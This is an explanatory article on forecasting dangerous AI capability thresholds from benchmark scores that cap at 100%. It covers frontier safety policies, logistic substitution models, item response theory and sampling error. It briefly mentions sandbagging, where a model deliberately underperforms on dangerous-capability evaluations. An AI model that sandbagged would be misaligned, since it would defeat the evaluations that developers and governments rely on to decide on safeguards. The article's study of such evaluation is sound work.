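# Forecasting when AI crosses dangerous capability thresholds from benchmark scores that stop at 100%

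## What is forecast: test scores, capability thresholds and real harm

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are estimates of when AI models will be able to help people cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Governments and the companies that build the most capable models want these estimates because safeguards take time to prepare. Much of the evidence available to them consists of test scores, which can't rise above 100% however much more the models learn.

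### Benchmarks and their limits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so that people can compare models with each other and over time. The tasks may be exam questions or programming problems. In cybersecurity, they are often practice systems with a planted flaw for the model to find and exploit. The result is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right, which is called a bounded score because it must lie between 0 and 100%.

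A straight-line forecast eventually goes outside those bounds. If the best score rose from 60% to 80% over the past year, a straight line gives 100% next year and 120% the year after. A usable forecast has to start flattening before it reaches 100%, and much of the difficulty is knowing where.

The range of meaningful scores on a test is usually narrower than 0 to 100%. The floor is the score that guessing alone would earn, which is 25% on questions with four options. A model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest has an expected score of k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 62.5% suggests that it can answer only half the questions without guessing. The ceiling is the highest score attainable in practice, which can be below 100% because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys are wrong. If the key is wrong for 6% of the questions, a model that answers every question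 correctly scores 94%. A model that scores 98% on that test has probably been exposed to the answer key.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them, and the saturation date is when this begins. On a test of 200 questions, a score around 93% has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so models scoring 92% and 94% may be equally good. Models can keep improving after the saturation date without their scores showing it. A test can become saturated within months of its release. Leading models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, though with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%.

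Those two November scores differ because of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A benchmark score always measures a model together with its elicitation.

### Capability thresholds

Developers and governments want to predict when AI will cross a capability threshold, rather than when a benchmark will saturate. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, usually defined in words, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how a company identifies its gravest risks, sets thresholds for them, tests its models against those thresholds, and adds safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies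 that have published such policies.

OpenAI uses two capability levels: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model reaches High under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

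A High rating in biology triggers security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before outside users get the model. When the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* appeared, OpenAI had not yet specified what measures a Critical rating would trigger. Its August 2026 post on Astra, then an unreleased model, lists them for cyber. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use in which the model acts through tools, including during training. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

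Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops the Gemini models, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber level is defined the same way, but for high-impact cyberattacks. For both levels, Google recommends the same grade of protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It releases such a model to outsiders only after an internal body has accepted the remaining risk based on a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards suffice.

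Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two biological thresholds and no cyber threshold in its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on a page updated on December 2. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it for work, from design through to dissemination, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

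At the lower threshold, Anthropic commits to automated filters on dangerous requests, access controls, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, and security measures. At the higher threshold, it applies protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and shares advice on early detection with policymakers. Anthropic covers offensive cyber capability separately, in a tiered Frontier Compliance Framework it published to satisfy SB 53, California's AI transparency law.

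All three companies base their thresholds on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other resources alone. But they differ on what those other resources are. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A model might help a novice much more than the tools of 2021 but only a little more than a 2023 chatbot. Two companies could therefore agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it counts as dangerous under their own policies.

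None of these definitions contains a test score. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold, because tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. This policy is reasonable for judging an existing model, but it gives forecasters no number to predict.

### Why lead time matters

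Safeguards come late if work on them starts only when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic was holding back its newest model while researchers developed protections against its use for unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not rule out a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. With more warning, researchers might have finished some of that work before the model was ready.

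OpenAI had even less warning about Astra. It reached its conclusion one night, after evaluations run "over the past few days", and announced the result the next day. It had more warning in biology. In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold but had not yet crossed it, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing.

Google builds lead time into its procedure by setting an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level, meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert and the level is a safety buffer, which only works if someone can estimate how fast models will cross it. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert. Anthropic's original policy set its buffer at a sixfold margin of scaling between the tested model and the threshold. Reviewing the first year, Anthropic (2026) conceded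 that it could not confidently predict that buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It dropped the figure but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Bounded scores are much better suited to showing that a model has not reached a threshold (a rule-out result) than to showing that it has (a rule-in result).

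Suppose evaluators give a model 200 four-option questions on how to fix failed virology lab procedures, and it scores 28%. Guessing would earn 25%, give or take about 3 points, so the model has shown no knowledge of the subject. A novice trying to grow a virus with its help would need it to answer at least some of those questions, so the evaluators can rule out the danger of a novice succeeding through its advice. A year later, another model scores 95%. It evidently knows what is in the protocols, but the novice still has to obtain materials, handle them competently and notice when something has gone wrong. Multiple-choice tests don't measure any of that, though laboratory trials with real people can. Knowledge is necessary for the danger but not sufficient, so the test can rule the danger out but can't confirm it.

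A low score rules out a dangerous capability only if the model performed at its best during testing. In the same first-year review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking several attempts and keeping the best. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the areas for which it is still developing tests.

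As scores rise, a developer may become unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold before it can confirm that it has. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards at launch while it was still evaluating whether the model needed them. OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Both companies applied safeguards because they could no longer rule a threshold out. A forecaster has to distinguish the date when that happens from the date when a model becomes dangerous, which may come later or may already have passed unnoticed.

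### Four links

Forecasting real harm from benchmark scores takes four inferences: from past scores to a future score, from the future score to an ability, from the ability to a threshold, and from the threshold to harm. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The real chances are unknown and probably not independent, but the example shows why a curve that fits past scores well is weaker evidence of future harm than it seems.

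Predicting the test score is the part most like ordinary forecasting. The prediction fails if progress speeds up or stalls, or if the forecaster assumes the wrong maximum score.

Even if a model reaches the predicted score on the predicted date, that score may overstate or understate its ability. A model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is, while poor elicitation will make a model look less capable. Saturation causes a different error, because two models with the same near-perfect score can differ widely on harder tasks.

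Deciding whether a model's abilities cross a threshold takes judgement, because the thresholds are defined in words. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling a threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July 2026, and its threshold for novel biological weapons in May. A forecast made that January would have used definitions that were out of date by the summer, even if its predictions about the models were correct.

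Harm also depends on factors other than the model. Someone has to want to cause it and get past the safeguards. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider how widely it will offer the model, how often people have attempted such misuse before, and whether a rival's equally capable model is already available with weaker safeguards. Defences also matter, and they differ between fields. Google expects automated cyberdefence and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals a model that is good at hacking, but it considers defences against certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats hard to build.

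## The Fisher–Pry substitution model

To predict a test score, a forecaster needs a curve that flattens as it nears an upper limit. Technology forecasters have long used such a curve for market shares, which also lie between 0 and 100%. The best-known version, from *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971), describes how a new product or process takes over a market from an old one, as synthetic detergent did from soap.

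The logistic curve predates the Fisher–Pry model. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, trace it to the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who applied it to population growth in 1838. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches found that hybrid corn had replaced traditional seed along similar S-shaped curves in different American states, though the change came a few years earlier in some states than in others.

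### The equation and the straight line

*The dynamics of technological substitutions*, by Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, quotes the three assumptions Fisher and Pry started from. The first is that many technological advances replace one way of meeting a need with another. The second is that the new way often replaces the old one completely. The third is that the percentage growth rate of the new technology's share is proportional to the share the old one still holds. Fisher and Pry also assumed that the constant of proportionality stays fixed once the substitution is under way, in practice when the new technology has a few percent of the market.

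Let f be the new technology's share, so that 1 − f is the old one's, and let k be the constant. The third assumption is then (1/f) df/dt = k(1 − f), or

df/dt = k f(1 − f).

While f is small, 1 − f is close to 1 and the share grows almost exponentially. Growth in percentage points is fastest when each technology has half the market, and it slows as the old technology's share approaches zero.

To solve the equation, put everything containing f on one side: df/[f(1 − f)] = k dt. Because 1/[f(1 − f)] equals 1/f + 1/(1 − f), integrating both sides gives ln f − ln(1 − f) = kt + a constant. If t₀ is the time at which the share reaches 50%, the left side is zero at t₀, and so

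ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀).

The left side is the logit of f, which converts a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any real value. A share of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6, while 10% and 1% become about −2.2 and −4.6. Solving for f gives the logistic curve, f = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), which is S-shaped and symmetric about its midpoint.

The logit form is the useful one for forecasting because it is a straight line. On logit paper, graph paper whose vertical axis is spaced by the logit, a forecaster can draw a line through past shares and extend it with a ruler. The extended line always stays between 0 and 100%.

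Fisher and Pry measured the speed of a substitution by its takeover time, the time the new technology needs to go from 10% of the market to 90%. The logit is −ln 9 at 10% and ln 9 at 90%, so it has to rise by 2 ln 9, which equals ln 81. Since it rises by k each year,

takeover time = ln 81/k ≈ 4.4/k.

Two observations are enough to draw the line. Suppose a new kind of paint has 5% of the market in year 0 and 20% in year 5. The logits are ln(5/95) = −2.944 and ln(20/80) = −1.386. The logit rises by 1.558 in five years, so k is 0.312 per year and the takeover time is about 14.1 years. The paint reaches half the market in year 9.4 and 90% in year 16.5. In year 15 its share is 85%, whereas a straight line through the two percentages gives 50%.

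Small errors in the early shares can change the takeover time a lot. If the paint really had a 4% share in year 0, the takeover time drops to 12.3 years. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warn readers of their charts about this, since the logit scale stretches the top and bottom of the graph. The example also can't test whether the model is right, because a straight line fits any two points.

### Seventeen substitutions

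Fisher and Pry tested it on 17 substitutions. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reprints their list, from which these seven come:

| New technology / old technology | Takeover time (years) | Year of 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic / natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Water-based / oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Open-hearth / Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Plastic / hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 |
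| Organic / inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
| Plastic / metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic oxygen furnace / open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |

To compare a substitution that took 58 years with one that took 10, Fisher and Pry rescaled time. They measured it from the midpoint, t₀, in units of half the takeover time: τ = 2(t − t₀)/takeover time. Every substitution then passes 10% at τ = −1, 50% at τ = 0 and 90% at τ = 1, and the equation becomes f = 1/(1 + 9^(−τ)), with no constants left to estimate. On this scale the data from all 17 cases fell close to a single curve. The main outliers came from synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort supported the switch.

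Part of this regularity comes from working with shares rather than total production, which changes with many outside events, many of which affect both technologies at once. In Japan in the 1950s, for example, total demand was growing so fast that soap and detergent could both grow while detergent's share climbed steadily. Peterka also points to steelmaking in the Soviet Union, where shares followed the same pattern without a free market.

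As Fisher and Pry claimed, the curve fits existing data remarkably well. But this is little evidence of forecasting skill, because they estimated the midpoint and takeover time for each substitution from the same data they then plotted. Rescaling guarantees that every case passes through the middle of the graph at about the right slope, which leaves only the finer shape to test. Many S-curves would pass that test. For example, a cumulative normal curve with the same midpoint and takeover time stays within about one percentage point of the logistic throughout.

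A forecaster has neither number early in a substitution. Fisher and Pry's midpoint for plastic in cars was an extrapolation, because it fell ten years after their paper came out. The forecaster also doesn't know whether the substitution will happen. If the newcomer is inferior, k is negative and its share shrinks; Peterka's example is the airship, which lost to the aeroplane. A collection of completed substitutions leaves out these failures.

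### More than two competitors

Open-hearth steel appears in the table once as the new technology and once as the old one. Its share must have risen and then fallen, which a single Fisher–Pry curve can't describe. The problem is larger in energy, where wood, coal, oil and gas have all held large shares of the market. If oil and gas each followed a logistic curve towards 100%, their shares would eventually add up to more than the whole market.

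Marchetti and Nakicenovic solved this by ordering the technologies by age and having each pass through growth, saturation and decline. The shares of growing and declining technologies follow straight lines on the logit scale. The oldest technology that is still growing is treated as the saturating one, and its share is whatever the others leave. If coal is declining and has 30% while gas is growing and has 15%, oil has the remaining 55%. As gas keeps growing, oil's share peaks and then falls.

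Marchetti and Nakicenovic start oil's logistic decline where the ratio of curvature to slope in the logit of its market share is smallest. From then on the logit falls in a straight line, and the next-oldest technology replaces oil as the one whose share is whatever the others leave.

They derived these rules from a few cases and then applied them to about 300, using 60 databases on energy use worldwide, in single countries and in subsystems such as electric utilities. The fit was consistently good. They were more careful about prediction, because a new energy source often grows quickly at first on outside money and slows at around 2 or 3% of the market, so a line through its first few points can be too steep. The model also can't predict when a new technology will arrive. For nuclear power they had a starting point but no reliable slope, so they assumed a "prudent" 6% of world energy in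 2000. Marchetti's trend lines, fitted to data from the 1930s, had matched oil's share of American energy up to 1970 to within 1%, but the rapid phase-out of coal that he and Nakicenovic projected did not happen.

### Deriving the curve from investment and cost

Fisher and Pry assumed that growth is proportional to the share left to replace. Peterka wanted to know why it should be, and tried to derive the curve from the finances of the producers. In his account an established technology pays for its own expansion. Suppose its output is P, each unit sells at price p and costs c to make, and adding one unit of yearly output requires an investment of a. If all the surplus goes into expansion, then

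a dP/dt = P(p − c),

so output grows at the rate (p − c)/a. The old and the new technology each have an equation of this kind. If both sell at the same price and need the same investment per unit, subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the price:

d/dt ln(P_new/P_old) = (c_old − c_new)/a.

The ratio of the two outputs equals f/(1 − f), so the left side is the rate at which the logit rises. If the cost difference is constant, the logit rises in a straight line, which is the Fisher–Pry result with k = (c_old − c_new)/a. A steelmaking process that saves $20 a ton and needs $200 of investment per ton of yearly capacity has a k of 0.1 and a takeover time of 44 years. The formula agrees with the economist Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of 12 industrial innovations, which found that firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable and more slowly when it needed more capital.

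Peterka's derivation lets a forecaster estimate k from engineering costs before there is much of a trend to extend, but it rests on some strong assumptions. A new technology can't fund its own start, so outside money has to cover the first few percent of market share. Costs also change as producers gain experience. Peterka argued that fluctuations matter little as long as the average advantage relative to investment persists, and that different investment needs change the result only slightly.

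The self-financing assumption is harder to defend for a market economy. Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, showed that it matches the way centrally planned economies set prices, with just enough profit to fund the industry's growth. Because capital flows in and out of industries in a market economy, Spinrad tried versions in which investors favour a technology based on its attractiveness and how widely producers already use it. These have the same mathematical form as Peterka's model but can behave very differently. In an industry that isn't growing, a technology with low operating costs can still spread quickly under Peterka's equation, but the shares don't change in Spinrad's market versions.

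*Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) derives the Fisher–Pry equation without reference to investment, from competition between two products when one has a constant advantage in "fitness", in the sense biologists use for competing species. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a logistic curve in the data which of these processes produced it. They all share the factor f because the new technology's present size helps it grow, whether through the profits it earns, the confidence it inspires or the sales it already makes.

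### Other S-curves

The logistic curve is symmetric, so a share takes as long to go from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. Many real substitutions are asymmetric, and forecasters have several alternative curves for them. In each formula below, f is a share of the final level.

The Gompertz curve, f = exp(−e^(−k(t − t₀))), is asymmetric. It grows fastest at about 37% and then approaches 100% slowly. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* for technologies that spread rapidly at first and meet resistance later.

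The Bass model, which marketing researchers use for new products, is df/dt = (p + q f)(1 − f), where p is the rate at which people adopt the product independently and q is the strength of imitation. With p = 0 it reduces to Fisher–Pry, in which a share of exactly zero can never start growing. With a positive p, the curve is asymmetric and growth is fastest at a share of (q − p)/(2q), which is below 50%. For p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, that share is 46%.

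The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, df/dt = k f(1 − f^β), has a parameter β that sets its degree of symmetry. It is the logistic curve when β = 1, and it approaches the Gompertz curve as β goes to zero if k grows in proportion to 1/β. Growth is fastest while f is below 50% if β is less than 1, and above 50% if β is greater than 1.

The choice between the logistic and the Gompertz curve matters most when a forecaster has only early data. Both curves can pass exactly through the paint's 5% in year 0 and 20% in year 5, but the logistic reaches 90% in year 16.5 and the Gompertz curve in year 27.

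Historical data seem to favour a somewhat asymmetric curve. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) compiled 120 growth histories, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β near 2/3, which grows fastest at about 46% of its ceiling, described them best. But Wagenvoort also found that averages can mislead, because pooling technologies with different speeds and starting dates produces a Gompertz-like curve even if each technology follows a logistic. Wagenvoort leaves open why technologies should follow this particular shape and acknowledges a bias towards technologies that succeeded.

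### From market shares to test scores

The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes how forecasters fit growth curves to a technology's performance as well as its adoption. Fitting them to an AI test score is a small extension. Let f be the share of questions that the best model answers correctly. Solved questions then replace unsolved ones, as detergent replaced soap.

The model's market-share accounting fits test scores well, in some respects better than it fits a real market. The shares of solved and unsolved questions always add up to 100%, and there is never a third competitor. Dattee and colleagues criticise diffusion models for treating the market as fixed in size and adoption as all-or-nothing. Those assumptions are doubtful for shoppers but suit a test, which has a fixed list of questions, most of them marked simply right or wrong. Unsolved questions also don't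 get harder, whereas an old technology may improve when a new one threatens it, as sailing ships did after steam arrived, and so delay its replacement.

The factor 1 − f has a counterpart on a test, since a model can gain less when fewer questions remain. But the gain need not shrink in proportion to the number of questions left, because the last unsolved questions are likely to be the hardest or to have faulty answer keys, whereas units of market share are roughly interchangeable.

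The factor f is hard to justify for benchmarks. In a market, existing users and producers spread the new technology, but solved questions on a test don't cause other questions to be solved. Without f, the equation becomes df/dt = k(1 − f). Its solution from a start at zero is f = 1 − e^(−kt), which isn't an S-curve because growth is fastest at the start and slows from then on. The slow start that many benchmarks show therefore needs another explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attributes it to the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks.

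In one setting, completed work may help a model solve what remains. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, followed five AI models as they worked on 134 long tasks for 12 hours each, with feedback on their attempts. The average score across tasks followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of working time. ByteDance's researchers explain this by treating each task as a network in which every part a model completes makes neighbouring parts easier. This resembles contagion in a market, but it happens within one model's attempt at one task, so it doesn't explain why scores rise from one model release to the next. The curve is also weak evidence for the explanation, because three other S-curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the logistic.

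How fast developers improve their models depends on factors such as computing power and research ideas. Methods do spread as developers copy each other, but there is no obvious reason for the rate of improvement to be proportional to the share of questions already solved on a particular test.

There is also less reason to treat k as constant. Peterka could tie k to a cost advantage and the price of new factories, which both tend to change slowly. But a developer can replace an AI model on the day its successor is ready, and a new training method can change the pace of improvement at once. Dattee and colleagues object that diffusion models treat the innovation as unchanging. Their objection applies fully here, because benchmark scores rise only because AI models improve.

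A forecaster also cannot assume that scores will eventually reach 100%, as Fisher and Pry assumed a new product would take the whole market. Their assumption left only two parameters to estimate. A test's ceiling may be below 100% and is usually unknown, so it becomes a third parameter. Some tests also have a floor above zero because guessing earns some points, whereas a new product starts with no market share.

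If test scores followed the substitution model, a logistic curve should consistently fit them best, but it did so on only two of the five AI benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer fitted a logistic, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the best scores over time on each benchmark, and chose between them with a statistic that penalises extra parameters. The logistic fitted best on a general-knowledge test and a set of hard science questions, but its advantage over the Gompertz curve was negligible on both. The straight line fitted best on two mathematics tests, and the Gompertz curve fitted best on the programming test HumanEval, with an estimated ceiling of 104%. Each comparison used ten data points or fewer.

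## Fitting an S-curve to a test score

The market model can't explain why a test score should follow an S-curve, but differences in difficulty between the questions can.

### Why steady progress gives an S-curve

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, gives each test-taker a latent ability, an unobserved number that statisticians infer from the answers. It gives each question a difficulty on the same scale. If a model has ability C and a question has difficulty d, the model's chance of answering correctly is

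σ(a(C − d)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which reverses the logit, and a sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

A model's expected score is its chance of answering a question correctly, averaged over all the questions. A weak model fails nearly every question, and a small gain in ability barely raises its score. The score climbs fastest when the model's ability is close to the difficulty of most of the questions. Once only the hardest questions remain, each further gain in ability adds less to the score.

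*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simplifies this by describing a whole test with one curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here D is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and α is larger when the questions are closer together in difficulty. The logit of the score is α(C − D), so if ability grows by g a year, the logit rises by αg a year. This is the Fisher–Pry line with αg in place of k, so the takeover time is 4.4/(αg).

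The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and estimated that the ability of the best models grew by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, scores on a test with an α of 1 take eight years to go from 10% to 90%, while scores on a test with an α of 4 take two. A test may therefore saturate quickly because its questions are similar in difficulty, rather than because models are improving faster.

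### What bends the line

The logit rises in a straight line only if ability grows steadily and the difficulties have the right distribution. Neither is guaranteed.

Growth in ability may speed up. *Rosetta Stone* allowed the growth rate to change once, and the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A forecaster using the earlier rate would have expected each later milestone to take almost twice as long as it did. The change is uncertain, though, because the same method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

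Difficulties may also cluster. Suppose half the questions have difficulty 0 and the other half difficulty 6, with a equal to 1 for all of them. The score rises from 13% to 37% as ability goes from −1 to 1, but only from 45% to 55% as ability goes from 2 to 4, and then from 63% to 87% as ability goes from 5 to 7. A forecaster who saw only the first half of this history could easily mistake the slowdown near 50% for the test's ceiling.

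Real tests do contain clusters of similarly difficult tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI and had estimated how long each task takes a skilled person. Difficulty for the models rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Once a model could do the 3-minute tasks, it needed little more ability to do the 30-minute ones, so a small gain in ability would raise its score sharply on a test full of such tasks.

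If question-by-question results are available, a forecaster can look for clusters of questions with similar difficulty before fitting a curve. *BRIDGE* (2026) includes a simple method for this, which estimates each task's difficulty from the logit of the share of models that solved it.

Even a smooth spread of difficulties needn't give a logistic curve. Suppose the lengths of a test's tasks are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and a model completes every task shorter than its time horizon and fails every longer one. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the score follows a cumulative normal curve over time, because it is the share of the bell curve that the horizon has passed. The score's probit (the inverse of that curve), rather than its logit, then rises in a straight line. Real models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, so their scores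 should fall between the two shapes.

*EdgeBench* describes a related problem with averages. If some groups of tasks have steeper logistic curves than others, the average score generally doesn't follow a logistic curve. If the tasks reach 50% at widely different times, the fitted slope and midpoint depend on which period the data cover. A curve fitted to the first half of a test's history can therefore predict the second half poorly, even if nothing about AI progress has changed.

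The formula also assumes that the same questions are hard for all models. This assumption failed for the hardest stage of *ProactBench* (2026), a test of how well models help beyond what the user asked for. The drop in the logit between that stage and another varied across models, with a standard deviation of 0.76. A developer's models can therefore score far from the trend line because they have unusual strengths, even if the developer is neither ahead nor behind overall.

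### A fit worked by hand

Suppose a test has 100 questions, guessing earns nothing and the ceiling is known to be 100%. The best model answers 20 questions correctly one year and 50 the next.

The logit of 20% is ln(20/80) = −1.386, and the logit of 50% is 0, so the slope is 1.386 a year. This equals ln 4, so the odds of a correct answer quadruple each year. They were 1 to 4 at the first score and 1 to 1 at the second. A year later they should be 4 to 1, a score of 80%, and a year after that 16 to 1, or 94%.

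Dividing any other score's logit by the slope gives the number of years after the second score when the line reaches it. For 90%, the logit is ln 9 = 2.197, and 2.197/1.386 is about 1.6 years. The table compares this fit with a cumulative normal curve and a straight line through the same two scores.

| Score | Logistic (years after second score) | Cumulative normal | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
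| 90% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The three curves reach 90% about three months apart and 99% well over a year apart. A forecast of when the score will be nearly perfect therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve.

An exponential curve does worse than any of these. The score grew 2.5-fold in the first year, so an exponential curve predicts 125% a year later. People do fit such curves to bounded scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a commentary, gives examples from charts by the business professor Ethan Mollick. One chart covered GDPval, a benchmark that compares models' work with that of human experts. Its exponential curve reached 87% on March 5, 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around April 21. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the exponential curve overestimated the scores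 of all eight of the latest models. Repeated errors in the same direction are a good sign that a curve has the wrong shape.

Scores flatten near the top even when ability grows at a constant rate, so the commentary is also wrong to treat the flattening as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) makes a logistic forecast from experienced workers' judgments of more than 60,000 AI responses to text-based job tasks. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, an increase in the logit of about 0.35 a year. If the logit keeps rising at that rate, success reaches a little over 91% at the start of 2030, whereas a straight line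 through the two percentages passes 100% in 2029.

The full forecast by Mertens and colleagues was a success rate of 88–97% by 2030, depending on task length. They describe it as an upper bound because it assumes that progress won't slow down. The range is narrow partly because length mattered little. Making a task ten times as long lowered the logit by only 0.27, which reduces a 60% success rate to about 53%. On tests where success falls more steeply with length, AI systems solve the short tasks long before the long ones.

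### Correcting for guesses

On a four-option test, the logit of the raw score has the wrong lower limit, because it treats the 25% floor as a quarter of the way to mastery when it is no progress at all. The correction is

corrected score = (p − 0.25)/0.75,

where p is the raw score. A raw 25% becomes 0, and 100% stays at 100%.

Suppose the best raw score on such a test rises from 40% to 62.5% in a year. The corrected scores are 20% and 50%, as in the earlier example, so the corrected logit rises by 1.386 a year. A raw score of 90% corresponds to a corrected 86.7%, which the line reaches 1.35 years after the second score. Without the correction, the slope is only 0.916 a year and the line takes 1.84 years to reach 90%, so ignoring the floor makes the forecast date about six months later.

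The correction assumes blind guessing. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others scores 50%, so its corrected score is one third even though it isn't sure of any answer. With a small sample of questions, a weak model may also score 23% through bad luck. Its corrected score is then negative, so it has no logit.

It is safer to leave the raw scores alone and put the floor into the curve, as p = 0.25 + 0.75σ(k(t − t₀)). An observed 23% can then be treated as random variation around an expected score of about 25%. The formula can also include a ceiling below 100%. The number of answer options gives the floor, but a forecaster usually has to estimate the ceiling. *Rosetta Stone* runs every curve from 0 to 100% in its main fit, though it acknowledges that real tests can have both a floor and a ceiling.

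### Sampling error, in points and in months

A score on 100 questions is a noisy measurement. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions, that is 5 percentage points at a score of 50% and 2.2 points at 95%.

In percentage points, then, high scores look more precise. On the logit scale they are less precise, because a small change near the top moves the logit a long way. The slope of the logit at p is 1/(p(1 − p)), and multiplying the standard error by it gives approximately

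1/√(np(1 − p)).

With 100 questions, the standard error of the logit is 0.20 at a score of 50% and 0.46 at 95%. In the worked example, the logit rises by 1.386 a year, so these errors are equal to nearly two months and four months of progress. At 99%, the error is equal to almost nine months. A test score therefore becomes a less precise measure of a model's position on the trend as it nears 100%.

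The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the model's true success rate is certainly 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual 95% confidence intervals on simulated results with known success rates. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

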